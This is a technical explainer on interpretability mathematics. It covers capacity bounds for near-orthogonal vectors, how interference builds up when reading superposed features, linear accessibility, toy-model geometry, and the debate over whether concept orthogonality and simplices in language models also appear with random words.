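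The condition does not depend on the original dimension D, and it depends on n only through its logarithm. Luisto's example is a collection of million-pixel images. At ε = 0.1, the formula above gives about 7,900 dimensions for 10,000 images and only 13,800 for 10 million.

We can get near-orthogonal vectors from the lemma by applying it to many orthogonal unit vectors and the origin. The distances to the origin control the vectors' lengths, and the distances between them control their angles. The errors add up, and Luisto shows that the cosines can reach 2ε/(1 − ε). To keep cosines within 0.1, we therefore have to preserve squared distances to within about 5 per cent, which requires many dimensions because the number needed grows with 1/ε². In 768 dimensions, with cosines of up to about a third, Luisto finds that the lemma guarantees 13 vectors. For cosines within 0.1, it guarantees more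 vectors than an orthogonal basis only once d is almost 30,000. The direct argument about random vectors does so from about 3,200.

The lemma gives poor numbers here because it addresses a harder problem, preserving the distances among any n points. Its bound for that problem can hardly be improved. Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that some sets of n points need a number of dimensions proportional to ln n/ε², even if the map is nonlinear.

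The lemma also covers only the points on the list. Any linear map into fewer dimensions sends some nonzero vectors to zero, so it always reduces the distance between some other points to zero. If the points on the list are feature vectors, the lemma guarantees that the angles between them are roughly preserved. But activations are sums of feature vectors, and the lemma does not cover every such sum.

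### The Welch and Alon bounds

To find out how many vectors cannot fit, write the cosines of all N vectors in an N × N table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to N. Since the vectors lie in d dimensions, at most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all d are equal to N/d, and that sum is N²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves

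sum of squared cosines over distinct pairs ≥ N(N − d)/d

where each pair counts twice. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this argument to derive the Welch bound. The largest squared cosine is at least as big as the average one, so

largest |cosine| ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

An arrangement can have the least possible total overlap without having equal overlaps. The pentagon from the toy experiments, with N = 5 and d = 2, is an example. Its squared cosines add up to 7.5, which is the minimum, but its largest cosine is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61.

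The Welch bound rules out the apparent result of a well-known demonstration. In the video version of Sanderson and Sun's lesson, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and used a program to push them towards right angles. In the resulting plot, every pair appeared to be between 89 and 91 degrees apart. Sanderson and Sun later explained that the program barely penalised pairs pointing in almost the same or opposite directions, and that a few such pairs were hard to see at the edges of the plot. By the Welch bound, 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions must include a pair more than 5 degrees from a right angle (an absolute cosine of at least 0.0995). At most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions can all be within one degree of perpendicular to each other.

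As N grows, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d, so it places no limit on N when we tolerate cosines larger than that. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a whole family of stronger versions, based on higher powers of the cosines. With fourth powers instead of squares, the bound is

(largest |cosine|)⁴ ≥ (1/(N − 1)) × (2N/(d(d + 1)) − 1)

For 4,096 dimensions and 89 degrees, this caps N at about 38 million. The true maximum is therefore between the 8,192 vectors from the Hadamard matrix and about 38 million.

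Alon uses the same trick to get a limit on exponential growth. Raising every entry of the table to the power p leaves the ones on the diagonal alone and shrinks the other entries from ε to εᵖ. The number of nonzero eigenvalues can increase, but only to the number of ways of multiplying p of the d coordinates together, with repeats allowed. Applying the eigenvalue argument to the new table, with a well-chosen p, gives

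d ≥ c ln N / (ε² ln(1/ε))

for some constant c, provided that ε is between 1/√N and ½. Turned around, N is at most exp(C dε² ln(1/ε)), where C is another constant. Adding random vectors one at a time already achieves ½ exp(dε²/2). The best possible arrangement can therefore improve the exponent by at most a factor proportional to ln(1/ε), which grows very slowly as ε shrinks. Alon's proof does not give a usable value for the constant, so the bound describes the rate of growth and cannot fill in a table for particular widths.

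### How close random placement comes to the best

The worst pair in a large set may have an unusually large overlap, so it also helps to measure the largest overlap of a typical vector. One measure is the average, over all vectors in the set, of each vector's largest absolute cosine with any other vector. For N random vectors in d dimensions, this average is roughly √(2 ln N/d). The largest absolute cosine over all pairs is closer to √(4 ln N/d), because it is the maximum of about N²/2 values instead of about N.

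SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial data set for testing sparse autoencoders, has about 16,000 feature vectors in 768 dimensions. The largest cosine between each vector and any other averages 0.14. The average is about the same for a billion random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and only 0.08 for ten trillion in 8,192 dimensions. A small test with thousands of features can therefore have more overlap between features than a large language model would have with trillions, if the model's feature vectors were random.

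A network cannot lower the average squared cosine much by arranging its vectors carefully. Random vectors have an average of 1/d, and by the Welch argument no arrangement can go below (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). For 16,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 5 per cent below the random average, and for trillions of vectors the difference is negligible.

The largest cosines leave more room for improvement. An argument to the contrary counts how many circular caps fit on the sphere, one centered on each vector, and gets a largest cosine of √(2 ln N/d), the same as for random vectors. But its caps have a radius equal to the smallest permitted angle, so they can overlap, and the count is not an upper limit. Using caps with half that radius, which cannot overlap, Luisto finds an upper limit of about 10¹³⁴ vectors for cosines within 0.1 in 768 dimensions. The same method allows about 10¹¹⁷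 vectors at exact right angles, where the true maximum is 768, so the volume count gives almost no information here. In simulations, Luisto could reach between a thousand and a hundred thousand vectors at a tolerance of 0.1.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tested this by optimisation. Starting from 2,000 to 32,000 random vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions, Guha adjusted them to reduce a penalty that depended almost entirely on the largest cosines. The largest cosine that remained was close to

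√(1.293 ln(N/d)/d)

For the best of 1,000 random sets of each size, the worst overlap was close to √(3.029 (ln N)/d). With 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, these formulas give 0.06 after optimisation and 0.19 for random vectors, while the Welch bound is 0.03. Random vectors therefore give a poor estimate of the worst overlap after optimisation when there are only about ten times as many vectors as dimensions. The estimate improves as N grows, because the relative difference between ln(N/d) and ln N shrinks.

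### Room for features is not evidence of features

These results answer one objection to superposition, that a layer 4,096 numbers wide cannot have distinct directions for more than 4,096 features. They do not indicate how many features a model stores, because the number of near-orthogonal directions that fit in its activation space depends only on d and ε, and is the same for an untrained network of the same width.

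Guha tries to connect the two by measuring ε in real models. Guha computes the cosine between every pair of a model's token embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, and sets ε to the mean plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this gives 0.0645. Guha's formula for random vectors gives about 277 vectors at that tolerance, but the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training has produced far more near-orthogonal directions than would be expected by chance.

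The formula requires every pair of vectors to be within ε, but Guha's method uses a cutoff at two standard deviations, which leaves some pairs above it. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the pairwise cosine similarities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so the method would give an ε of 0.031, which is smaller than Llama's. Guha also observes that ε tends to be smaller in wider models and suggests that they may favour stability over capacity. Random vectors show the same trend, since their ε is 2/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

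Guha uses the formula for optimised vectors to estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for 40 million directions, which extrapolates to more than a thousand times the size of the largest set in the experiment. This estimate uses a version of the formula with four fitted constants; the simpler version, with one constant, gives about 2 billion. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and that they describe the maximum number of directions that could fit, not the number a model has learned.

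When a sparse autoencoder has more vectors than the space has dimensions, the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but many could be near-duplicates. The count therefore does not support Guha's claim that the millions of vectors from Claude 3 Sonnet must be near-orthogonal because they far outnumber the dimensions. The researchers also chose the number of vectors before training the autoencoder.

The clearest counterexample is the five-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, where the network dropped three features that were often active even though the plane had room for all five in a pentagon. The arrangement also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which one objective produces small separate shapes such as pentagons and another tends to produce a single large block of overlapping vectors, so geometry determines which arrangements are possible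 but does not predict which one will result from training.

A network may not benefit from keeping every pair of features nearly perpendicular. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* cites a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that overlap between related features lets a network generalise from one to another. A count of near-orthogonal vectors excludes arrangements in which related features overlap substantially.

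Well-separated vectors also don't guarantee that a network can distinguish its features. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees from each other, are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be. They add up to zero, so an activation in which all three features are equally active is identical to one in which none are.

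## Reading features back when many are active

Packing counts are based on the overlap between pairs of feature vectors, but an activation is a sum of many vectors. Even when every pair overlaps only slightly, the interference from many active features can add up.

### How interference adds up

Suppose that the m feature vectors are independent random unit vectors, that k features are active with value 1, and that we read each feature by taking the dot product with its own vector. For an inactive feature i, the correct reading is 0. If we number the active features from 1 to k, the actual reading is

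aᵢ·x = aᵢ·a₁ + aᵢ·a₂ + … + aᵢ·aₖ

Each cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The cosines are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and

standard deviation of the interference = √(k/d)

An active feature has almost the same interference on top of its own value of 1, with k − 1 in place of k.

When k = 50 features are active in d = 4,096 dimensions, a single overlap is typically about 0.016. Together, the fifty overlaps produce an error of about 0.11, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If all fifty had the same sign, the error would be 0.78.

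An error of 0.11 is harmless in one reading, but a network with a million features has a million readings. The largest of m bell-curve values lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero, which is 5.3 for a million. The largest false reading is therefore near 0.6, more than half the value of an active feature. If we count a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, we will count about three inactive features along with the fifty active ones.

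This result is sensitive to k. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used just under 300 vectors per token on average. With k = 300 and a width of 4,096, the standard deviation rises to 0.27, and about 32,000 of the million inactive features would pass. The formula also assumes that the feature vectors use all d dimensions equally. If they were spread over only 500 effective dimensions, the standard deviation for k = 50 would be 0.32.

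### How wide a layer must be

The width needed to avoid such errors depends on how the decoder works and on whether it must succeed for every combination of active features or only for typical ones.

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Garg and colleagues restate its central theorem, from 2006. If d is of order k log(m/k), there are feature vectors that allow a decoder to recover every combination of k active features exactly. The decoder picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

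The proof requires any combination of up to 2k feature vectors to have about the length it would have if the vectors were orthogonal. Two different combinations of k features then cannot produce the same activation, because their difference involves at most 2k features and its length is not zero. A slightly stronger form of this condition ensures that the combination with the smallest sum is the right one. Random vectors satisfy it once d is of order k log(m/k), which is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from m. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma does not by itself cover every such combination, because it preserves distances only between points on a fixed list.

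Such a decoder is not linear, since it solves an optimisation problem for each activation. Matching pursuit, a simpler non-linear decoder, finds the feature with the largest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation, and reads what is left. The subtraction removes the interference that a strong feature causes, which a single dot product cannot do. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that transformers can run step-by-step decoders of this general kind. That does not show that language models do so.

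Each layer of a network begins with dot products, so Garg and colleagues studied what dot products can achieve alone. They required one dot product per feature to give that feature's value to within ε, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1.

A width of order k² log m is enough. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k overlaps cannot add up to more than ε, whatever their signs. Random vectors have overlaps this small with probability at least 1 − δ if

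d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

With a million features, fifty of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the overlaps must be below 0.01. The formula then gives about 553,000 dimensions, even if we require only a nonzero chance of success.

Garg and colleagues show that a much smaller width is impossible by putting the dot product of every probe with every feature vector into an m × m table. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the table's rank is at most d. By Alon's rank bound, if d is too small, the table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal, and so must any large enough part of it. In the example, every group of about 5,000 features would have to contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

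Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least 2k features interfere with the same probe. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction. An input that activates exactly k of these produces an error larger than ε. The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The bound contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate a width for the example.

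The same limit applies if features are on or off and a reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the dot product does not help, because neither ever reverses the order of two readings.

Vompa's bound is for typical inputs. The feature vectors are random, drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. The set of active features is not random, but someone has to fix it before the vectors are drawn. The feature values can have any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the vectors. Without other noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

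d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The proof uses the variance k/d from above. Vompa shows that large interference is no more likely than a bell curve with this variance suggests, so a given reading fails with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). By the union bound, the chance that any of the m readings fails is at most m times this. In the same example, the required width is about 7,600 for a 1 per cent chance of failure and rises only to 14,100 for a chance of one in a billion.

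| Result | Decoder | Inputs covered | Order of d | d for m = 1,000,000, k = 50, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Non-linear | Every combination, recovered exactly | k log(m/k) | About 500 times an unspecified constant |
| Garg and colleagues | One dot product per feature | Every combination | Between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m | 553,000 is enough |
| Vompa | One dot product per feature | A combination fixed before the vectors are drawn | k log m | 7,600 is enough, with 99% probability |

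A layer 7,600 wide would still fail on some inputs. Someone who knew the random vectors could activate the fifty features that overlap most with a given feature. Those overlaps would average about 4.1 standard deviations and together shift that feature's reading by about 2.4. Keeping the error in even this one reading within 0.5 would require a width of about 170,000.

Applying Vompa's probability bound to all 10²³⁵ sets of fifty features, with every choice of signs, shows that random vectors can handle every input at a width of about 237,000. The figure of 553,000 is therefore more than twice what is necessary, but the worst case still needs a far greater width than the typical one.

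Ordinary text is closer to the typical case, because it isn't written to confuse a probe. However, Vompa assumes that which features are active is unrelated to the positions of their vectors, and this is doubtful for a trained network. Training adjusts the vectors according to which features occur together, so the actual interference can be smaller or larger than √(k/d).

### Detecting a feature and measuring its value

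Whether a linear reading works also depends on how we score it. Take again a width of 4,096 and a million features, with about fifty active at a time. A threshold of 0.5 finds nearly all the active features and lets in about three false ones. But a linear regression would explain only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in a feature's value. Each feature is active on only one input in 20,000, so its value has a variance of 0.00005, while the interference has a variance of 0.012. Shi and colleagues derive a general limit for uncorrelated features with equal variance: on average, linear readings can explain at most a share d/m of the variance, where d is the width and m is the number of features.

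A ReLU can raise this score considerably. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number h = z₁ − z₂ stores two features, each independently active with probability p. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both are active. At p = 0.01, this decoder explains 99 per cent of the variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50 per cent however rare the features are.

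This is compatible with Garg and colleagues' result that a ReLU does not help detection. The ReLU improves the score in this example by setting spurious negative values to zero, and a detection threshold ignores those values anyway. A low regression score for a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network does not represent a feature.

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

So far we have read each feature with its own vector aᵢ, which Garg and colleagues call its representation vector, but the probe vector bᵢ can differ from aᵢ. The reading is accurate only if bᵢ has little overlap with the representation vectors of the other active features. This requirement does not restrict the angle between two representation vectors.

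Suppose a network represents "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so reading "cat" with its own vector gives 0.8 when only "happy" is active. The probe (1, −4/3) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Likewise, the probe (0, 5/3) reads "happy" without interference from "cat".

Garg and colleagues prove that this can also work with far more features than dimensions. A simple version of their construction starts with near-orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and adds two coordinates:

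aᵢ = (cᵢ, 3, 0)  and  bᵢ = (cᵢ, 0, 3)

The extra coordinates do not affect the readings, because bᵢ·aⱼ is still cᵢ·cⱼ. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while each feature's representation vector and probe vector have a cosine of only 0.1. A researcher who compared the representation vectors would find them in a narrow cone and might conclude that the features are too entangled to read separately, although each is as readable as before.

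This requires longer vectors, which in the construction have length √10, or about 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that if all representation and probe vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must point in almost the same direction as its representation vector, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. The usual view that each feature has its own nearly orthogonal direction therefore depends on a limit on vector length.

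This distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of vectors for reading features and another for rebuilding activations. Researchers have disagreed about which set contains the true feature directions, and Garg and colleagues argue that a feature can have two. The distinction also matters for interventions. Adding the "cat" probe to an activation in the plane raises the reading for "cat" by 2.8 but lowers the reading for "happy" by 2.2. Adding the representation vector for "cat" raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged.

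### Regular shapes in toy models

Diagrams of superposition often show feature vectors as the corners of a regular shape. These shapes come from the 2022 toy models, in which Elhage and colleagues made all features independent, equally important and equally rare. In the main experiment of this kind, a network compressed 400 features into 30 numbers, then read the features back using the same weights, followed by a bias and a ReLU. The representation vectors therefore had to serve as the probe vectors too, unlike in the construction above.

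Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had. They divided the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features with opposite vectors score 1/2 each. As the researchers varied how rare the features were, the scores clustered at a few fractions:

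| Shape | Fraction of a dimension per feature | Cosines between its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Another cluster, at 3/8, corresponds to a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Random vectors would not produce these clusters. Among 400 random unit vectors in 30 dimensions, nearly all would score close to 0.07.

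The ReLU explains much of this. When a single feature is active, negative readings of the others add no error, because the ReLU sets them to zero. Training therefore pushes the feature vectors apart, much as electrons on a sphere repel each other. The features also formed small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others.

The vectors within a group are not close to orthogonal. Random vectors have small overlaps across all pairs, whereas these networks had large overlaps concentrated in a few pairs. This arrangement works well for rare, independent features, because two features in the same small group are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

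When features occurred together, the networks tended to make them orthogonal, or placed them side by side if there was not enough room. With even less room, the networks merged two correlated features into one vector for their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite vectors.

### Words that occur together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the same kind of network but replaced the artificial features with words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded whether each word appeared, as a 1 or a 0. The network had to compress these 10,000 values into a few hundred numbers and then recover them. It was trained on about 1.6 million examples. In this setup, the correlations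 between features are realistic and the true features are known.

The reading of word i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|² zᵢ + (the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ) zⱼ over the other words j) + bias

where wᵢ is the word's vector. If words are independent, the sum in the middle is noise. If they are correlated, it contains information about word i.

If two words always appear together, the network could give each its own unit vector, with squared lengths that add up to 2. It could also give both words the same vector, with length 1/√2, so that the squared lengths add up to only 1. Each word then contributes 1/2 to its own reading and 1/2 to the other's, so both readings are correct. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

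Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, favours the shared vector because its total squared length is smaller. The difference grows with the number of features. Separate unit vectors for 10,000 words have a total squared length of 10,000. If the data varied in only 800 directions, a network of width 800 could reconstruct all the words with a total squared length of 800. Real text varies in more directions than that, so sharing is only approximately accurate.

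The results fit this account. In two-dimensional plots, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used opposite pairs, as in the 2022 experiments, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

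Weight decay has a different effect when features are independent. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained networks on 1,000 independent features, some more frequent than others. With little or no weight decay, the networks represented almost all the features, but with strong weight decay they represented only about as many as they had dimensions. In both studies, weight decay penalizes giving every feature its own unit vector. Networks can reduce this penalty by letting correlated features share vectors, but when features are independent, the main way to reduce it is to drop some of them.

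The best evidence for constructive interference comes from comparing a word alone with the same word in context. Given only the word "Beatles", the network barely reconstructed it. In 81 per cent of the held-out examples that contained the word, the other words improved the reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the reading for "Beatles" low. The network therefore both used correlations and filtered out interference for the same word. The disadvantage is that the network reconstructs words poorly in unusual contexts. "Christmas" on its own got a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1.

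Prieto and colleagues also tested which words a linear decoder could recover. The decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance for the names of the months, no two of which were exactly orthogonal. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a threshold of 0.5 with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a non-linear one.

These counts are weaker evidence for sharing. The 522 words could fit in 800 dimensions with little overlap, and almost no set of learned vectors is exactly orthogonal. Rare words also tend to get low linear scores even when a threshold could detect them, for the reason given above.

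A plausible reason for the difference from the earlier experiments with correlated features is that word occurrences share much more structure. Prieto and colleagues point out that the 2022 features were correlated only in small sets and still varied in many independent ways, so sharing vectors lost a lot of information. The clusters also appeared with a second collection of text and in a two-layer transformer. But the transformer's task was to list the words that had already appeared, which is closer to the original experiment than to predicting the next token.

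### Which geometry superposition predicts

Superposition forces some feature vectors to overlap, but it does not determine how the overlap is distributed. The vectors can be nearly orthogonal, form opposite pairs or form clusters of related words. The training data, the training objective and the penalty on weights influence which arrangement appears.

A cluster of feature vectors with similar meanings is therefore not evidence against superposition, or evidence that the network represents each feature accurately. Prieto and colleagues found that words still clustered by meaning when the network explained less than 30 per cent of their variance. The network had learned which words occur together, but often not whether a particular word was present.

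Liu and colleagues make the more specific prediction that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions (d), squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d, and so does the part of the loss they cause. They report that four families of open language models fit this prediction, which offers a geometric explanation for why wider models have lower losses. But random unit vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so the fit does not show that training arranged the vectors in any particular way.

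Linear accessibility makes a stronger prediction about pairs of features that are active together. The probe vector of one must have little overlap with the representation vector of the other, unless the overlaps cancel or carry useful information. Testing this requires both sets of vectors and a record of which features occur together. The angles between representation vectors are not enough, because readings can fail when the angles are close to 90 degrees and work when they are close to zero.

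## Orthogonal concepts and simplices that random words also produce

Two papers from the University of Chicago used angles as evidence about how language models organise meaning. They reported that unrelated concepts are orthogonal, that a category is orthogonal to the distinctions within it, and that the subdivisions of a category form a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Critics then got the same shapes from random words. The critics were right about the plots, but later controls support part of the original claim.

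### An inner product from the vocabulary

In its last step, a language model compares the final activation λ with an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. It assigns token y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

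Training gives no reason to expect separable concepts to be orthogonal. As with the residual stream's coordinates, an invertible change of coordinates can alter the angles between concepts without affecting the model's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

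Park and colleagues therefore looked for a different inner product, xᵀMy, which they call causal if it is zero for every pair of separable concepts. To find M, they assume that the value of one concept for a random vocabulary word gives little information about a separable concept. Learning that a word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves d free parameters, which they have no principle for setting. They choose the values that make M the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix.

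Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Suppose the vocabulary has mean zero, with a variance of 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4, which gives the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

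Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. The pairs matched the direction much better than random word pairs did for all but one concept, the relation between a thing and its parts. Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to each other, but the concepts about verbs overlapped, as did some of the concepts about languages.

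Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, most were orthogonal only after whitening.

### Categories as vectors

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to categories. Adding a vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. Otherwise the vector would mix two concepts. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero with it.

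This requirement gives each category vector both a length and a direction, so the vectors can be added and subtracted. Park and colleagues prove that a parent category is orthogonal to the difference between a child category and the parent. For example, let animal be (3, 0, 0), mammal (3, 2, 0) and bird (3, 0, 2). Both mammal − animal and bird − animal are orthogonal to animal. But mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.69, because both include the animal vector.

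The theory represents a category as the shape whose corners are the vectors for its subdivisions. If the model can give the k subdivisions any combination of probabilities, this shape is a simplex, which has k corners and spans k − 1 dimensions. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird and fish cannot lie on one line, because moving along that line could not make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird.

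Park and colleagues ran their tests on Gemma-2B, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They estimated vectors for 957 categories from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words all have about the same value, well away from zero. The resulting vector is similar to the average of the words' whitened vectors, so averages are good enough for the calculations below. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero across the hierarchy, and plots of animal words showed the predicted triangle.

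### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), ran the same code on three cases where they thought the results should not hold. The first used emotion words in six groups, such as joy and sadness. The second used five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each; the first category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine". The third kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

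In the plots, the nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality as the animal categories and also formed simplices. So did the animal categories with untrained vectors. The joy words were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics had expected negative values. In their abstract, they describe the original results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

### Why random words pass

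Golechha and colleagues explain the orthogonality with a vocabulary of six tokens in a model of width six. Whitening makes the spread equal in all six dimensions, and six vectors can only be spread equally if they have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Any six independent vectors therefore become orthogonal after whitening.

We can now invent categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and the other three are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". If the whitened vectors have length 1 and the blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, then

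blegg·lant = 1/3

blegg·blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0

The theorem predicts this relation between parent and child, but the categories here are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues write blegg as the sum a + b + c, which would make the last product −2. The relation holds only if blegg is the average.) The whitening formula also subtracts the mean, so the six vectors span only five dimensions. Their pairwise cosines are then −1/5 instead of 0, but blegg·(lant − blegg) is still 0.

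When there are more tokens than dimensions, whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal, but it does minimise their overlap. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, their average squared cosine is exactly the minimum from the Welch argument. For a vocabulary and width like Gemma's, the typical cosine is then 0.022 whatever the model has learned, which matches the 1/√d spread of random vectors.

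But that figure is an average over 33 billion pairs. Each word could have a cosine of 0.2 with a hundred related words, and those pairs would contribute only 3 per cent of the total squared overlap. Whitening a large vocabulary therefore makes most pairs of words nearly orthogonal but can leave related words close together. In the six-token vocabulary, whitening removes all such structure.

Near-orthogonality alone does not explain the result for parents and children. If x and y are independent random vectors of the same length, y is nearly orthogonal to x, but y − x has a cosine of about −0.71 with x. Nonsense categories pass the test because the parent's words include the child's. Suppose a parent has n words, whose whitened vectors are random with squared length d. The parent's average then has squared length d/n. Each word makes up 1/n of that average, so its dot product with the average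 is also about d/n. The same is true of the child's average, because all the child's words are among the n. Therefore

parent·(child − parent) ≈ d/n − d/n = 0

Park and colleagues give a version of this derivation in the final version of their paper.

The plots are affected similarly. A reader of *Intricacies* pointed out that the mammal words had been used to calculate the axes, so they would have landed in the expected part of the plot anyway. The nonsense plots had the same flaw. The average of 100 random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a length of √(2048/100), or about 4.5. Along that average, the 100 words have values near 4.5 and other words have values near 0, both with a standard deviation of about 1. A hundred unrelated words therefore form a clear cluster on an axis computed from them.

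Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie exactly on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points form a simplex with probability 1.

Other points are also very unlikely to fall inside the shape. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A hull with k corners spans at most k − 1 dimensions, so the hull of a few points has no volume in the full space, just as a triangle has no volume in a room. Even with more corners than dimensions, the hull is still very unlikely to contain another random point. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which implies that it would take around 2¹⁰²⁴/2048 random points, or about 10³⁰⁵, before another point was likely to fall inside their hull.

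### The replies

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied in a comment that the axes in the critics' plot of joy and sadness came from sadness and from all the emotions together, so the plot had no axis for joy. When Park estimated the vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness − joy, which the critics had described as orthogonal in their caption, was 0.68.

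A cosine of 0.22 is about ten standard deviations above zero for random vectors of this width. The theory predicts a positive value because joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, though the critics expected a negative one. Some of the similarity could also come from words that appear in both lists. For example, "displeasure" is in the lists for both anger and disgust.

The critics also worried that a model can't be steered both ways between opposites if they are orthogonal. But the contrast between joy and sadness is the difference between their vectors, which one can add or subtract. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, the critics reported a further argument from Park and colleagues that "sad" and "joy" need not be anti-correlated, because some contexts make both more likely. The critics remained concerned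 about steering.

On the main point, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper added several.

In one control, the researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine was then far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone did not explain the orthogonality. That conclusion is correct but shows little about Gemma, since independent random vectors would also give a cosine of about −0.71.

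In another, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept the WordNet categories, so "mammal" might contain the vectors for "sandwich" and "France". The parent was still orthogonal to child − parent, as the calculation above predicts for any nested lists.

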